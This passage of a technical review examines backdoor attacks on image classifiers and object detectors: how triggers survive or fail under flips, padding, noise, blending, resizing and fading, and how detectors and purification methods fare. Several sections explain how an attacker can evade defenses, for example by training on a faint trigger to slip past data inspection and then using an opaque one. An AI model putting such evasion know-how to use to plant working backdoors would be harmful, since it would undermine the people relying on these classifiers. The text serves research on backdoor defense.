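It is known to fail against triggers that work only on certain kinds of picture. The same team trained a model in which the trigger turned seven classes, such as cats and airplanes, into "horse". The ASR was 98% for these classes but only 20% for ships and 12% for trucks. Such a backdoor depends on the object as well as the trigger, so mixing in another object can disturb it. Clean and stamped pictures still had different scores, but a threshold based only on clean pictures could not separate them reliably.

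Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) described SCALE-UP, a detector that multiplies all the pixel values instead of mixing in other pictures. The user makes several brighter copies of a picture, for instance with values three, five and seven times as high, and caps them at 255. The score is the share of copies that the classifier gives the same label as the original. They found that stamped pictures keep their label much more often than clean ones, so a high score suggests a trigger.

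This fits the earlier finding that brightening the grey pixels of a grey-and-black patch did not lower the ASR. Multiplying pixel values by three turns the patch's grey pixels white and leaves its black pixels black. It also turns much of an ordinary photograph white, erasing the detail there.

The cut-off at 255 should also make the method fail on some pictures. In the earlier example of a white trigger at an opacity of 0.2, a bright pixel rose from 200 to 211. Multiplying by three brings both values to 255, so the trigger disappears at that point. For the dark pixel, multiplying by three increases the difference from 47 to 141. A faint trigger might therefore survive in dark pictures and vanish in bright ones. False alarms are likely for pictures that are already almost pure black and white, such as MNIST digits, because multiplication hardly changes them.

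To use TeCo, another 2023 detector, the user applies corruptions such as blur, noise and changed contrast to an image, each at several strengths. For each type of corruption, the user records the mildest strength that changes the label. The score is the standard deviation of these strengths.

Liu, Li and colleagues, who developed TeCo, found that clean pictures tend to withstand different corruptions about equally well, while stamped pictures do not. For example, a classifier might stop giving a clean picture its original label at strength 3 for blur, 3 for noise and 4 for contrast, a standard deviation of about 0.5. It might stop giving a stamped picture the target label at strength 1 for blur but only at strength 5 for noise and contrast, a standard deviation of about 1.9.

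*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) supports this finding for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. It tested a chequerboard trigger that makes a detector miss objects. Blurring the picture sharply reduced the ASR, but changing its contrast had almost no effect. Accuracy on clean pictures declined much more evenly across transformations.

TeCo's score depends on the trigger surviving some corruptions better than others. An image whose trigger survived every corruption equally well, or failed under all of them at the same strength, would get a low score, as an ordinary picture does.

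### Why a trigger can be both fragile and robust

ShrinkPad stops the trigger from working by slightly changing its size and position. STRIP makes a larger change by blending the picture with other images, and it detects triggered inputs because the trigger still works after blending. These results are compatible because the two methods change different properties of the picture.

| Change to the picture | Trigger's position | Trigger's pattern | Object | Does the backdoor fire? |
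|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | moves to the other side | mirrored | easy to recognize | rarely, unless the trigger is symmetrical |
| ShrinkPad-4 | usually moves | smaller and slightly blurred | usually recognizable | rarely for a small patch |
| Strong random noise | same | largely intact | hard to recognize | almost always |
| Mixing in another picture | same | fainter | mixed with a second object | almost always |
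| Multiplying pixel values | same | often higher contrast | loses detail | often |
| Blur | same | loses fine detail | loses detail | much less often for a chequerboard |

A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, and both the trigger and the object affect the scores. Flip and ShrinkPad change a small patch's position and appearance but leave the object recognizable. Noise and mixing leave the patch in its training position while making the object harder to recognize. This lowers the score that the attacker's label must exceed, even if the patch has also become fainter.

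Li and colleagues' noise tests on ResNet-34 are consistent with this explanation. For the label-consistent attack, stronger noise reduced clean accuracy from 93% to 45%, but the ASR rose slightly, from 98.7% to 99.6%. Some of the increase may come from ordinary errors, but the noise clearly did not disrupt the trigger as much as it did the object.

The blur result shows that the trigger's pattern matters as well as its position. Blurring a fine chequerboard averages its black and white squares into grey, so the pattern disappears without moving. Raising the contrast keeps the pattern and may make it clearer.

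A trigger can therefore escape one kind of defense but not another. The symmetrical trigger survived Flip completely, but STRIP might still detect it. STRIP may miss a trigger that works only on some classes, but ShrinkPad might stop that trigger if it is a small patch in a fixed place.

### Repairing incoming pictures

Recent defenses try to remove the trigger from the picture and then recover the correct label. Researchers often call this "input purification", but it changes only the picture, while purification as defined earlier changes the model's weights.

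One approach is to damage the whole picture and then repair it, aiming to restore the object without the trigger. ZIP, a method from 2023, blurs the picture or removes its colour, then restores it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy on CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced the ASR of a blended trigger from 100% to 3.6%, but left the ASR of a label-consistent attack at 88%. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the ASR of a blended trigger also remained at 88%. ZIP uses each transformation at a fixed strength, which may be too weak for some triggers.

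ODPure, a method for object detectors, uses many corruptions at several strengths instead. A diffusion model repairs each corrupted copy, the detector processes all of them, and a vote keeps the objects that appear consistently. The vote is necessary because a single corruption often isn't enough. In one example, blurring and repairing the images still left an ASR of 30% and reduced the standard measure of detection accuracy from 78% to 52%. With the full method, Zeng and colleagues reduced the ASR of an attack that changes objects' labels to 1.5% on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Detection accuracy rose from 0.4% under attack to 52%. These results are encouraging for object detection, but they don't show how well the method would work for classifiers.

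A second approach is to find the trigger and repaint only that part of the picture. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call their version TRIM. A separate program first divides the picture into regions, and TRIM skips those that cover more than a quarter of it, since they probably show the main object or the background. It repaints each remaining region in turn to match its surroundings and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM flags the region as suspicious. It then repaints all the suspicious regions in the original picture and uses the label the classifier gives the result.

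Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average ASR from 98% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. On the ImageNet photographs, the ASR fell from 78% to 5.1% and clean accuracy from 82% to 77%. The 78% average includes one attack with an ASR of only 10% before any defense, so it understates how successful the other four were.

TRIM did worst against input-aware triggers, which differ from picture to picture. It reduced their ASR from 98% to 16%. Its results for blended triggers are hard to interpret because the main comparison apparently used triggers of 3×3 pixels, so "blended" may mean a faint patch rather than a pattern across the whole picture. A whole-picture pattern would be a harder test, because TRIM repaints only limited regions.

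Clean accuracy also depends on how much TRIM is allowed to repaint. With a 24×24 patch on ImageNet photographs, it was 78.5% when TRIM could repaint only the most suspicious 15% of candidate regions, but 38% when it could repaint half of them. The slower version, which repaints with a diffusion model, takes about seven seconds per picture. TRIM saves time by storing its results for regions it has already checked, so later pictures need less repainting. This could also preserve mistakes, since a trigger once recorded as harmless might pass unchecked the next time.

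TRIM tests one region at a time, so it can miss triggers that appear together. If a picture contains two triggers and either one is enough to produce the target class, repainting one won't change the label, and neither looks suspicious. TRIM still reduced the ASR to 3.5% in a test with two triggers, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that a stronger trigger can hide a weaker one. An attacker with an ordinary patch backdoor could not exploit this just by adding a second copy of the patch elsewhere, because the backdoor would probably not respond to it there. The second copy could work if the model had been trained to respond to the patch in many positions.

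## How does training decide which trigger variants work?

A patch backdoor usually responds to its trigger in new positions only if the trigger's position varied during training. By contrast, a model trained on a faint trigger often responds even better to a more opaque one, though a model trained on an opaque trigger may not respond to a faint one.

### How a convolutional network learns a position

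Several features of convolutional networks let them learn where a pattern is in an image. A patch backdoor may therefore depend on the patch's position, although it would work anywhere in the image if only the network's shared filters mattered.

One is padding. To apply a 3×3 filter at the edge of an image, the network needs values for neighbouring pixels that don't exist, and it usually sets them to zero. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, and a filter takes the value of a pixel and subtracts the values of the pixels to its right and below it. For a white pixel in the bottom right corner, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For a white pixel in a mid-grey area, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The same filter therefore responds to the white pixel in the corner but not to the other one.

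Pooling adds another way to learn positions. VGG-19, one of the two networks that Li and colleagues tested, pools four times before its last group of filters, halving the width of its grid of responses each time. On a 32×32 picture, those filters therefore work on a grid of only 2×2 cells, one for each quarter of the picture. A 3×3 filter centred on any of these cells covers all four and gives each a different weight, so the same response can have a different effect depending on which quarter it comes from.

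In some networks, the final layer also has separate weights for every cell of the last grid, so the position of a response directly affects the label. ResNet-34, the other network in that study, normally averages each filter's responses over the whole grid, which discards their positions. Even so, flipping the picture lowered the patch's ASR on ResNet-34 from 100% to 0.8%. The flip also mirrors the patch, so position may not explain the whole drop. But averaging evidently doesn't make a backdoor work at every position, presumably because earlier layers have already used information from the border.

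These features let a network learn a position, but they don't explain why it would. When every poisoned image has the patch in the same corner, those images don't show how the model should treat a patch elsewhere. The model may learn to ignore it from the clean images. Small dark-and-grey shapes appear all over ordinary photographs, which have ordinary labels. A model that responded to such a shape anywhere would mislabel some of these photographs, and it can avoid these errors by responding only in the corner.

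Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it fits two other results. ShrinkPad was less effective against triggers computed from a network, which look less like anything in an ordinary photograph. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, a 2026 mathematical analysis of backdoor poisoning, found that an attack works best when its trigger changes the image in a way that ordinary images rarely vary. Gu and colleagues' single bright pixel is an extreme case, because it is in a corner that is dark in every MNIST image, whereas a bright pixel in the middle would be part of many digits.

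### Cropping before or after stamping

Li and colleagues randomly cropped each training image before stamping the trigger on it, so the trigger stayed on the same nine pixels. Many training programs crop and flip images at random, and doing so after stamping moves the trigger.

The difference is large even for a small crop. Padding a 32×32 image by four pixels on every side leaves 9 · 9 = 81 possible positions for a 32×32 window. If the image already has a 3×3 patch in its bottom right corner, these windows divide as follows:

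| What happens to the patch | Windows (of 81) |
|---|---|
| Whole patch visible, in its original place | 1 |
| Whole patch visible, moved by up to four pixels in each direction | 24 |
| Part of the patch cut off | 24 |
| Patch completely cut off | 32 |

The model would therefore learn from the whole patch in 25 positions. The backdoor would then probably still work when the patch moved two or three pixels, the distance that brought the ASR below 50% when the patch stayed in one place during training. About 40% of the poisoned images would lose the patch completely but keep the attacker's label, so they would be mislabeled images with no trigger. If the patch were at least four pixels from the edge, it would stay whole in all 81 positions.

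When training images are randomly flipped left to right after stamping, half of the poisoned images have a mirrored patch in the bottom left corner. The model learns to respond to that patch too, so flipping every incoming picture gives a user little protection.

Two studies with the same trigger, network and images could therefore reach opposite conclusions about position just because the trigger was stamped before cropping in one and after cropping in the other. Li and colleagues mention their order only in a short paragraph of an appendix, although their finding that backdoors are fragile may depend on it. The 1.6% ASR under ShrinkPad-4, which they measured on a backdoor whose patch had never moved in training, may also depend on it.

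### Models trained on a moving trigger

Li and colleagues also trained models on triggers that moved. They stamped the trigger on each poisoned image, then applied a random flip, followed by ShrinkPad with a random shrinking size of up to four pixels. They used one random setting per image because training on every combination would have taken too long.

They also transformed the clean training images in the same way. Otherwise, only the poisoned images would have had the black border left by the padding, and the border itself could have become a trigger. ASR under ShrinkPad might then have been high only because the model responded to black borders.

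The results were as follows (ASR in percent):

| Trigger that moved in training | Network | No transformation | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | VGG-19 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Opaque patch | ResNet-34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Faint patch | VGG-19 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Faint patch | ResNet-34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Symmetrical trigger | VGG-19 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 97.2 | 90.9 |
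| Symmetrical trigger | ResNet-34 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

Neither transformation stopped the opaque patch at all, although both had cut its ASR to below 2% when the patch stayed in the same position during training. The fragility in the first experiment therefore came from how the researchers trained the model, and other patch backdoors may not share it.

The tolerance also had a limit close to the range used in training. When the same team shrank the test images by more than four pixels, the ASR fell sharply. They then fixed the test shrinkage at four pixels and trained models with different maximum shrinkages. As that maximum rose to four pixels, the ASR climbed from about zero to almost 100%. This is the clearest evidence that training decides which positions and sizes work, because little else changed between these models.

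The symmetrical trigger did somewhat worse, probably because fewer training images carried it. The attacker stamped it on a quarter of the target class's training images (1,250 in CIFAR-10), but stamped the opaque patch on a quarter of the whole training set. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs more examples to learn a trigger that varies more, and the symmetrical trigger's ASR did fall as they widened the range of variation.

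On VGG-19, the symmetrical trigger had a higher ASR after ShrinkPad-2 (97.2%) than without any transformation (86.0%). Most of the poisoned training images had probably been shrunk to some extent, so the model had less training on the full-size trigger.

The parts of the network that mattered most for a transformed stamped picture also changed. They had been similar to those for a clean picture, but were now similar to those for an untransformed stamped picture. The moving trigger also worked in the few photographs of printed images in which the fixed trigger had failed.

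### Triggers in random places

Other attacks place the trigger at random from the start. The "Random Backdoor" in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a set of patterns and a set of locations for each target class, and aims for any of the patterns at any of the locations to produce that class. According to Abad and colleagues, the locations were the corners and the middle of the top and bottom edges, so the model learned a few separate places rather than a continuous area. It might or might not respond to a trigger halfway between two of them.

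*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared a black square in a fixed place with the same square in random places. These were the two most successful of the four triggers tested on photographs of flowers. On CIFAR-10, the fixed square was still in the top two, but the randomly placed one was not. Random placement may therefore make a backdoor harder to plant on some datasets. The researchers don't appear to have tested models trained on the fixed square with a moved square, which would have shown how much tolerance to movement random placement adds.

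In all these experiments, the attack also succeeds partly because the model has already learned from similar triggers. *Lilith* (2026), a study of triggers that differ between training and test time, points out that attacks that create a new trigger for each image also expose the model to a wide variety of triggers during training, so they are less flexible than they look. According to the same paper, it remains unclear what allows a model to respond to triggers unlike those in its training data.

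### Real objects as triggers

When someone wears a trigger, its position and size vary slightly between photographs, even without random cropping. To test this, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers for *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. In most of the photographs, the volunteers wore one of seven everyday triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, one of two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana or earrings.

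The researchers used these photographs to retrain three existing face recognizers. During training, they randomly flipped all the photographs, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height (22 pixels in a 224×224 picture). The trigger was already in the photograph, so it moved with the face.

When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, the six triggers other than the earrings had an ASR of at least 94% on all three networks, except that white tape had 81% on one. Photographs without a trigger had an ASR of about 10%, as expected with ten people if the target person's own photographs count as successes.

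The backdoors also worked when the trigger in training was an approximation of the real one. Wenger and colleagues digitally added sunglasses or a bandana to clean photographs and trained models on them. Real sunglasses and bandanas then activated the backdoors about as well as the digital ones. The larger triggers still mostly worked when the test photographs were blurred, compressed or had noise added, even though none of the training photographs had been altered this way.

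This is much more tolerance than the 3×3 patch showed, but the study doesn't show how much of it came from moving the images during training, because the objects were also large and varied naturally between photographs. Training the same models without the random flips, rotations and shifts would help separate these explanations.

The earrings had an ASR of only 58% to 85%. To find out why, the researchers digitally moved the earrings around the picture and trained new models for each location. The ASR fell as the earrings moved away from the centre of the face. Sunglasses and bandanas also worked less well off the face, where the ASR dropped from 99% to 81% for sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for bandanas.

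The researchers trained and tested each model with the trigger in the same location, so the results show where a backdoor is easy to plant, not how far the trigger can move afterwards. Location probably mattered because the researchers retrained only the last two layers of each recognizer. The earlier layers had learned to recognize faces, and an object beside the face may produce few responses that the retrained layers can use.

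A backdoor that tolerates one change to its trigger may not tolerate another. These backdoors worked when the trigger moved with the wearer, but often failed when the trigger was faded by mixing two photographs. STRIP, the detector that mixes pictures, caught only 11% to 41% of the photographs with these triggers, at a threshold chosen to reject 5% of clean ones. Wenger and colleagues explain that real objects are hard to see once two photographs are mixed, so the label changes as it would for a clean picture.

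### Training at one opacity and testing at another

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, studied fading and resizing much more systematically. They trained a separate model on each version of a trigger, for example at opacities from 0.2 to 1, and tested every model with every version. The experiments covered 13 triggers from seven attacks and used four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, German road signs and celebrity faces. Most models were ResNet-18s, usually with 5% of their training images poisoned.

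The results for a square patch on CIFAR-10 included the following (ASR in percent):

| Opacity in training | Test at 0.2 | Test at 0.3 | Test at 0.5 | Test at 0.7 | Test at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 89 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 21 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 46 | 97 | 100 |

An ASR of 10% here means that the trigger has no effect, because the test images apparently include those from the target class.

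When the trigger had an opacity of 0.2 in training, it was too faint for the model to learn, and even a fully opaque patch had an ASR of only 26% in testing. When the training opacity was 0.3 or above, the backdoor also worked at every higher opacity, but not at much lower ones. The model trained at 0.3 responded to almost every triggered image at every opacity from 0.3 to 1, while the model trained on an opaque patch hardly responded at 0.3.

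Lin and colleagues call the success of stronger triggers "generalization" and the failure of weaker ones "overfitting". They use "overfitting" to mean that the model has come to depend on the trigger being strong, whereas the term usually means that a model has learned details of its training examples that don't apply to new ones.

The opacity below which a trigger is too faint to learn is less certain. In another table in the same paper, the patch had an ASR of only 12% when the model was trained and tested at an opacity of 0.3, compared with 99% in the main results. At 0.4, the ASR in that table was 68%. The overall pattern is the same, but the threshold varies between training runs or settings.

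### Why a stronger trigger usually works

A simple model explains most of this pattern. Suppose a trigger with opacity α raises the target class's score by kα, where k measures how strongly the network responds to the trigger. The backdoor fires if kα is greater than b, the correct label's lead over the target class without the trigger.

Training increases k until the model labels its poisoned images correctly by a comfortable amount, c. After that, the error on those images is close to zero, and there is little to push k any higher. At the end of training:

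k · (training opacity) ≈ c, so k ≈ c / (training opacity)

A faint training trigger therefore produces a larger k than a strong one. At test time, the backdoor fires when k · (test opacity) is greater than b, which gives:

(test opacity) / (training opacity) > b / c

If this is right, the ASR should depend on the ratio of test opacity to training opacity rather than on either one alone. The CIFAR-10 results fit this well. In every model trained on the square patch at an opacity between 0.5 and 1, the ASR is halfway between 10% and 100% at an estimated test opacity of 45% to 54% of the training opacity. On the other three image collections, the range is roughly 40% to 60%.

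The halfway point is higher for a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image, at between 63% and 72% of the training opacity, so fading this trigger by a third causes about half of the loss. A pattern across the whole image is therefore not necessarily more robust to fading than a small patch.

Real networks are more complicated, and b differs from picture to picture, so the ASR falls gradually. But measurements inside the networks support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues identified the parts of the network most involved in the backdoor and compared their responses to triggered and clean images. The responses were easier to tell apart when the test trigger was more opaque, and harder to tell apart when the training trigger was more opaque.

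The same reasoning may explain why Li and colleagues could lower the ASR by darkening the grey pixels of their patch but not by brightening them, since only darkening weakened the contrast that the model had learned. Moving a patch, say three pixels to the left, makes it neither stronger nor weaker, and a higher k doesn't help if the network doesn't respond to a patch in that position.

### When a mismatch beats an exact match

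For a fixed test trigger, the best training trigger is often slightly fainter. With Hello Kitty at an opacity of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 test images, the ASR depended on the training opacity as follows:

| Training opacity | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 92 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 85 | 33 | 14 |

The exact match reached 97%, slightly less than training at 0.07 or 0.1 did. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* reports the same rise and fall as the training trigger gets stronger, using a 2×2-pixel corner trigger, and derives it mathematically. A very weak training trigger has too little effect on the model, while a very strong one makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they may influence training less.

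When the test trigger is too faint for a model to learn, training on a more opaque version can also work better than training on the test trigger itself. With the square patch at a test opacity of 0.2, raising the training opacity from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the attack success rate (ASR) from 13% to 89%.

Chen and colleagues had already used such a mismatch in 2017, with their faint and opaque glasses. Shokri Kalisa (2023), in a thesis at Delft University of Technology, also questioned whether the two strengths have to match. The thesis concerned federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Lin and colleagues' main contribution is measuring the effect across many triggers and datasets.

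They also tried using two trigger opacities across the poisoned images, which still made up 10% of the training set. The best model trained on one opacity had a worst-case ASR of 10.6% across the test opacities, so the trigger had almost no effect at at least one of them. When half of the poisoned images had a trigger opacity of 0.7 and the other half 0.1, the worst-case ASR was 92.8%. This figure appears in the paper's abstract as the result for a mixture of 1 and 0.1, but the worst-case ASR for that mixture is only 67.0% in the results table.

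A trigger at an opacity of 0.1 is too faint to plant a backdoor by itself. Presumably, the model learns to link the pattern to the target class from the stronger examples, and the faint ones then extend that link to lower opacities. In the experiment with moving triggers, training on a wider range of positions also made the backdoor work over a wider range at test time.

### Why size is less predictable

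Changing a trigger's size often has a similar effect. One trigger that Lin and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 was a picture of a bomb. A model trained with the bomb 10 pixels wide had an ASR of 98% at that width but only 16% at 5 pixels. A model trained with it 5 pixels wide had an ASR of 79% at that width and 85% at 10 pixels. Pasquini and Böhme likewise found that shrinking a face trigger weakened the attack more than enlarging it did.

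But a larger trigger doesn't always work. On the celebrity faces, which were 128 pixels wide, a model trained with a flower 8 pixels wide had an ASR of almost 100% at that width and 37% at 12 pixels. The ASR was about 28% even when the trigger had no effect, so making the flower 50% wider nearly disabled the backdoor. With a Pokémon picture that was also 8 pixels wide in training, the ASR was still almost 100% at 24 pixels.

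Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of overlap between the small and large versions. They tested this by training with a white ring and a fan-shaped flower, each at 8 pixels. The ring's ASR was 33% at 12 pixels, while the flower's was still almost 100% at 14. Enlarging the ring moves its line off the area it used to cover, whereas the flower spreads from one point and so still covers more of its original area.

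Enlarging a trigger can both strengthen it and move parts of it. Enlarging it helps if the original area still contains a similar pattern, but can fail, as moving the trigger can, when that area no longer matches. Raising the opacity doesn't move the pattern, which is probably why its effect is more regular.

WaNet, the attack that bends the image slightly, is another exception. Its ASR generally rose as the bending became stronger, but it fell at some points. With one WaNet model for the celebrity faces, the ASR dropped from 99% to 44% before rising again to 85%.

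Abad and colleagues found that trigger size affected attack success more than the share of poisoned images did, but they did not change the size between training and testing.

Lin and colleagues ran a small test of physical triggers on models trained with digital versions of them. They photographed stickers of different sizes and held translucent pink sheets of different opacities in front of the camera. The attacks could succeed when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than in training, and failed when it was smaller or fainter. The attack success rate (ASR) was generally lower than with digital triggers.

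### How a mismatch affects defenses

An attacker can use a mismatch between the training and test triggers to hide the trigger from one defense at a time. A faint trigger is harder to find in the training data. Spectral Signatures, a method that looks for training images with unusual responses inside the network, found 98.6% of the poisoned images when the patch had an opacity of 0.9, but only 12.8% at 0.4. The backdoor trained with the fainter patch still had an ASR of 96.5% when the test patch was opaque.

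Detectors that check incoming pictures have the opposite weakness. Lin and colleagues trained a model on an opaque patch and tested it with the patch at an opacity of 0.7. The ASR fell only from 99.7% to 91.6%, but the detectors became much worse at spotting triggered pictures. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random triggered picture a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.80 for STRIP and from 0.96 to 0.62 for SCALE-UP.

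Whether STRIP detects a trigger seems to depend on the trigger's opacity relative to its opacity in training, as in the simple model above. STRIP mixes a picture with another one, which fades the trigger further. A trigger already at 70% of its training opacity is closer to the point at which the backdoor stops firing, so the label changes, as it would for a clean picture. The finding by Gao and colleagues that STRIP detects triggers with an opacity of only 0.1 is consistent with this, because their models had been trained on triggers that faint.

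Methods that inspect the model detected backdoors better when the training trigger was faint. FeatureRE, which searches for a pattern that drives the model to the target class, wrongly classified models trained on an opaque patch as clean. An attacker who trains on a faint trigger to hide it in the data may therefore make the backdoored model easier to detect. However, FeatureRE also found an effective pattern in a model trained at an opacity of 0.2, even though the planted trigger had almost no effect on that model. Finding such a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the attacker's trigger works.

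RAB is a defense that trains many models on noisy copies of the training data and combines their predictions. Its effectiveness also depended on the opacity of the training trigger. It reduced the ASR by 80% when the opacity was 0.3 but failed at 0.5, where strong test triggers still had an ASR of more than 98%. It lowered clean accuracy by over 10% regardless.

All these tests used models that still had their original backdoor. Lin and colleagues left retraining, pruning and other forms of purification to future work, so their results don't show whether the same relation between training and test opacity holds in a purified model.

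## Do purified models respond to trigger variants they were not tested on?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether purified models respond to ordinary triggers that have been moved, resized, faded or blended. Researchers usually purify a backdoored model, stamp test images with the training trigger at its original position, size and opacity, and report the attack success rate (ASR). The closest evidence comes from *Lilith*, which tests defended models on triggers that the attacker fixed in advance, but the attacker designed those triggers to work on models that had never seen them. How each kind of purification works gives some indication of what a direct test might find.

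### Four ways to purify a model

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, but no triggered images. This is realistic, because a user who had images with the trigger would already know about the backdoor. Most purification methods rely on fine-tuning, pruning, distillation or unlearning.

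Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean images, usually for a short time. The model never receives a triggered image, so any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect. This can happen when the backdoor depends on weights that also matter for clean images and that shift during the extra training. However, a backdoored model already labels clean images well, so its error starts low and its weights may hardly move. Some methods therefore change the weights deliberately. For example, feature shift tuning (FST) moves the final layer's weights away from their original values while keeping clean accuracy high.

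Fine-tuning uses no information about the trigger, so it can't single out one version of it. It may well weaken the response to all versions by a similar amount, but a stronger trigger can still activate the backdoor. In the simple model of opacity described earlier, a trigger of opacity α raises the target class's score by kα, and the backdoor fires if this exceeds b, the correct label's lead. Suppose the training opacity was 0.5 and the backdoor originally fired at any opacity above 0.25. If fine-tuning cuts k to a third of its value, the backdoor fires only above 0.75. The model then passes the usual test, which uses the training opacity, but an opaque trigger still works.

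Pruning sets the output of selected neurons to zero, often followed by fine-tuning to restore accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues trace the idea to Gu and colleagues, who suggested that some parts of a backdoored network serve the normal task and others serve the backdoor. In Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method, the defender runs clean images through the network and removes the neurons that stay mostly inactive, assuming they respond mainly to the trigger. Other methods learn which neurons to prune.

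Pruning will probably work against trigger variants that depend on the same neurons as the original. Lin and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in a backdoor responded more strongly as the trigger became more opaque. Opacity therefore seems to affect how strongly these neurons respond rather than which ones do, so removing them should stop the trigger at every opacity. The same may be true of position, because pruning a convolutional network usually removes whole filters, and each filter is applied across the entire image. Pruning is less certain to work against a resized trigger, because larger squares or thicker lines may activate other filters.

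Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), a 2021 method, works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored model and fine-tune the copy on clean images. This copy is the teacher.
2. Run clean images through the teacher and through the original backdoored model, which is the student.
3. Train the student to label the images correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image activates a layer.

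The training therefore minimizes a sum of two terms, with β setting the weight of the second:

loss = labelling error + β · (difference between the attention maps, summed over the layers)

NAD changes the student more than fine-tuning alone would, because the student has to match the teacher's inner layers as well as the labels. But it still uses only clean images, so if the fine-tuned teacher responds to a more opaque or larger trigger, nothing in the second step trains the student to ignore it. There is no more reason to expect NAD to stop every variant than there is with fine-tuning.

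In unlearning, the defender stamps a trigger on clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. This teaches the model that the trigger doesn't determine the label, but only for the versions of the trigger that the defender used.

When Li and colleagues varied a patch's position and size during training, the backdoor worked over roughly the range they had used and failed beyond it. Unlearning may also work best over the range of triggers it includes. If the patch was always in the same corner during training, unlearning it there may be enough, because the backdoor responds weakly elsewhere anyway. But if the patch moved during training, unlearning it in one corner could leave the backdoor working in the others.

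A model that has unlearned a faint trigger may also still respond to an opaque one. If the trigger raises the target class's score by k at full opacity, it raises the score by about 0.3k at an opacity of 0.3. A defender who unlearns the trigger at that lower opacity gets correct labels on those images once 0.3k is less than b, the increase needed to change the prediction. But if k is still between b and about 3.3b, the opaque trigger produces the target class. Training usually continues until there is some safety margin, which narrows this range without necessarily closing it. A defender who knows the trigger can reduce the risk by stamping it at many positions, sizes and opacities during unlearning.

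Fine-tuning, pruning and NAD use only clean images, so the model sees neither the training trigger nor its variants during purification. A low ASR for the training trigger is therefore some evidence about the variants too. That evidence is weaker when researchers use the same ASR to choose the defense's settings. For example, a researcher who tries several pruning levels and reports the one that best removes the training trigger has fitted the defense to that trigger. In their 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, Abad and colleagues identify biased selection of such settings as one of the gaps in current evaluations.

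Purification is also unreliable in more ordinary tests. Dunnett and colleagues ran 122,236 experiments with 16 methods and eight attacks, and found that many methods gave some protection but their performance varied considerably. Most newer methods were not substantially better than two early ones. Testing a purified model on a trigger variant is informative only if the method worked against the training trigger.

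### Reconstructed triggers

A defender who wants to use unlearning usually has to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, described by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, is the best-known way to do this. The defender searches for a trigger for each class in turn:

1. Start with an arbitrary pattern and an arbitrary opacity for each pixel.
2. Stamp the pattern on clean images and adjust the pattern and the opacities so that the model gives the chosen class to more of them.
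3. While doing so, keep the total opacity, summed over all pixels, as small as possible.

Making a classifier output a particular class usually takes a large change to the picture, but a backdoor's target class may need only a small one. Neural Cleanse therefore reconstructs a trigger for each class and compares their total opacity. It usually flags a class if its total is unusually small and its anomaly index, which measures how far the total is from the median, is above 2. The defender can then train the model to ignore the reconstructed trigger or use the trigger to choose which neurons to prune.

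The search has no access to the training trigger, so nothing in it favours a pattern that looks like it. It can stop at any pattern that produces the target class at a low total opacity. Lin and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on models trained on a square patch at different opacities. Some of their results were:

| Training opacity of the patch | ASR of the patch (%) | ASR of the reconstructed trigger (%) | Total opacity of the reconstructed trigger | Anomaly index |
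|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 100 | 593 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 68 | 100 | 405 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 100 | 261 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 99 | 100 | 241 | 40 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 341 | 30 |

No pixel can have an opacity above 1, so a total of 341 means that the reconstructed trigger covers at least 341 pixels, a third of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image. Even if the total counts each of the three colour channels separately, the trigger covers at least 114 pixels. The training trigger was a square patch in one place, so the reconstructed trigger must have had a different shape and extended well beyond the patch. It may still have included the patch's original position, since the total doesn't show where the pattern was strongest.

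In the first row, as in the earlier FeatureRE test at this opacity, the search found a working pattern even though the planted patch had almost no effect. With a total opacity of 593, this pattern changes more than half the picture and may simply make it look like the target class. Unlearning it would probably have little to do with the planted trigger.

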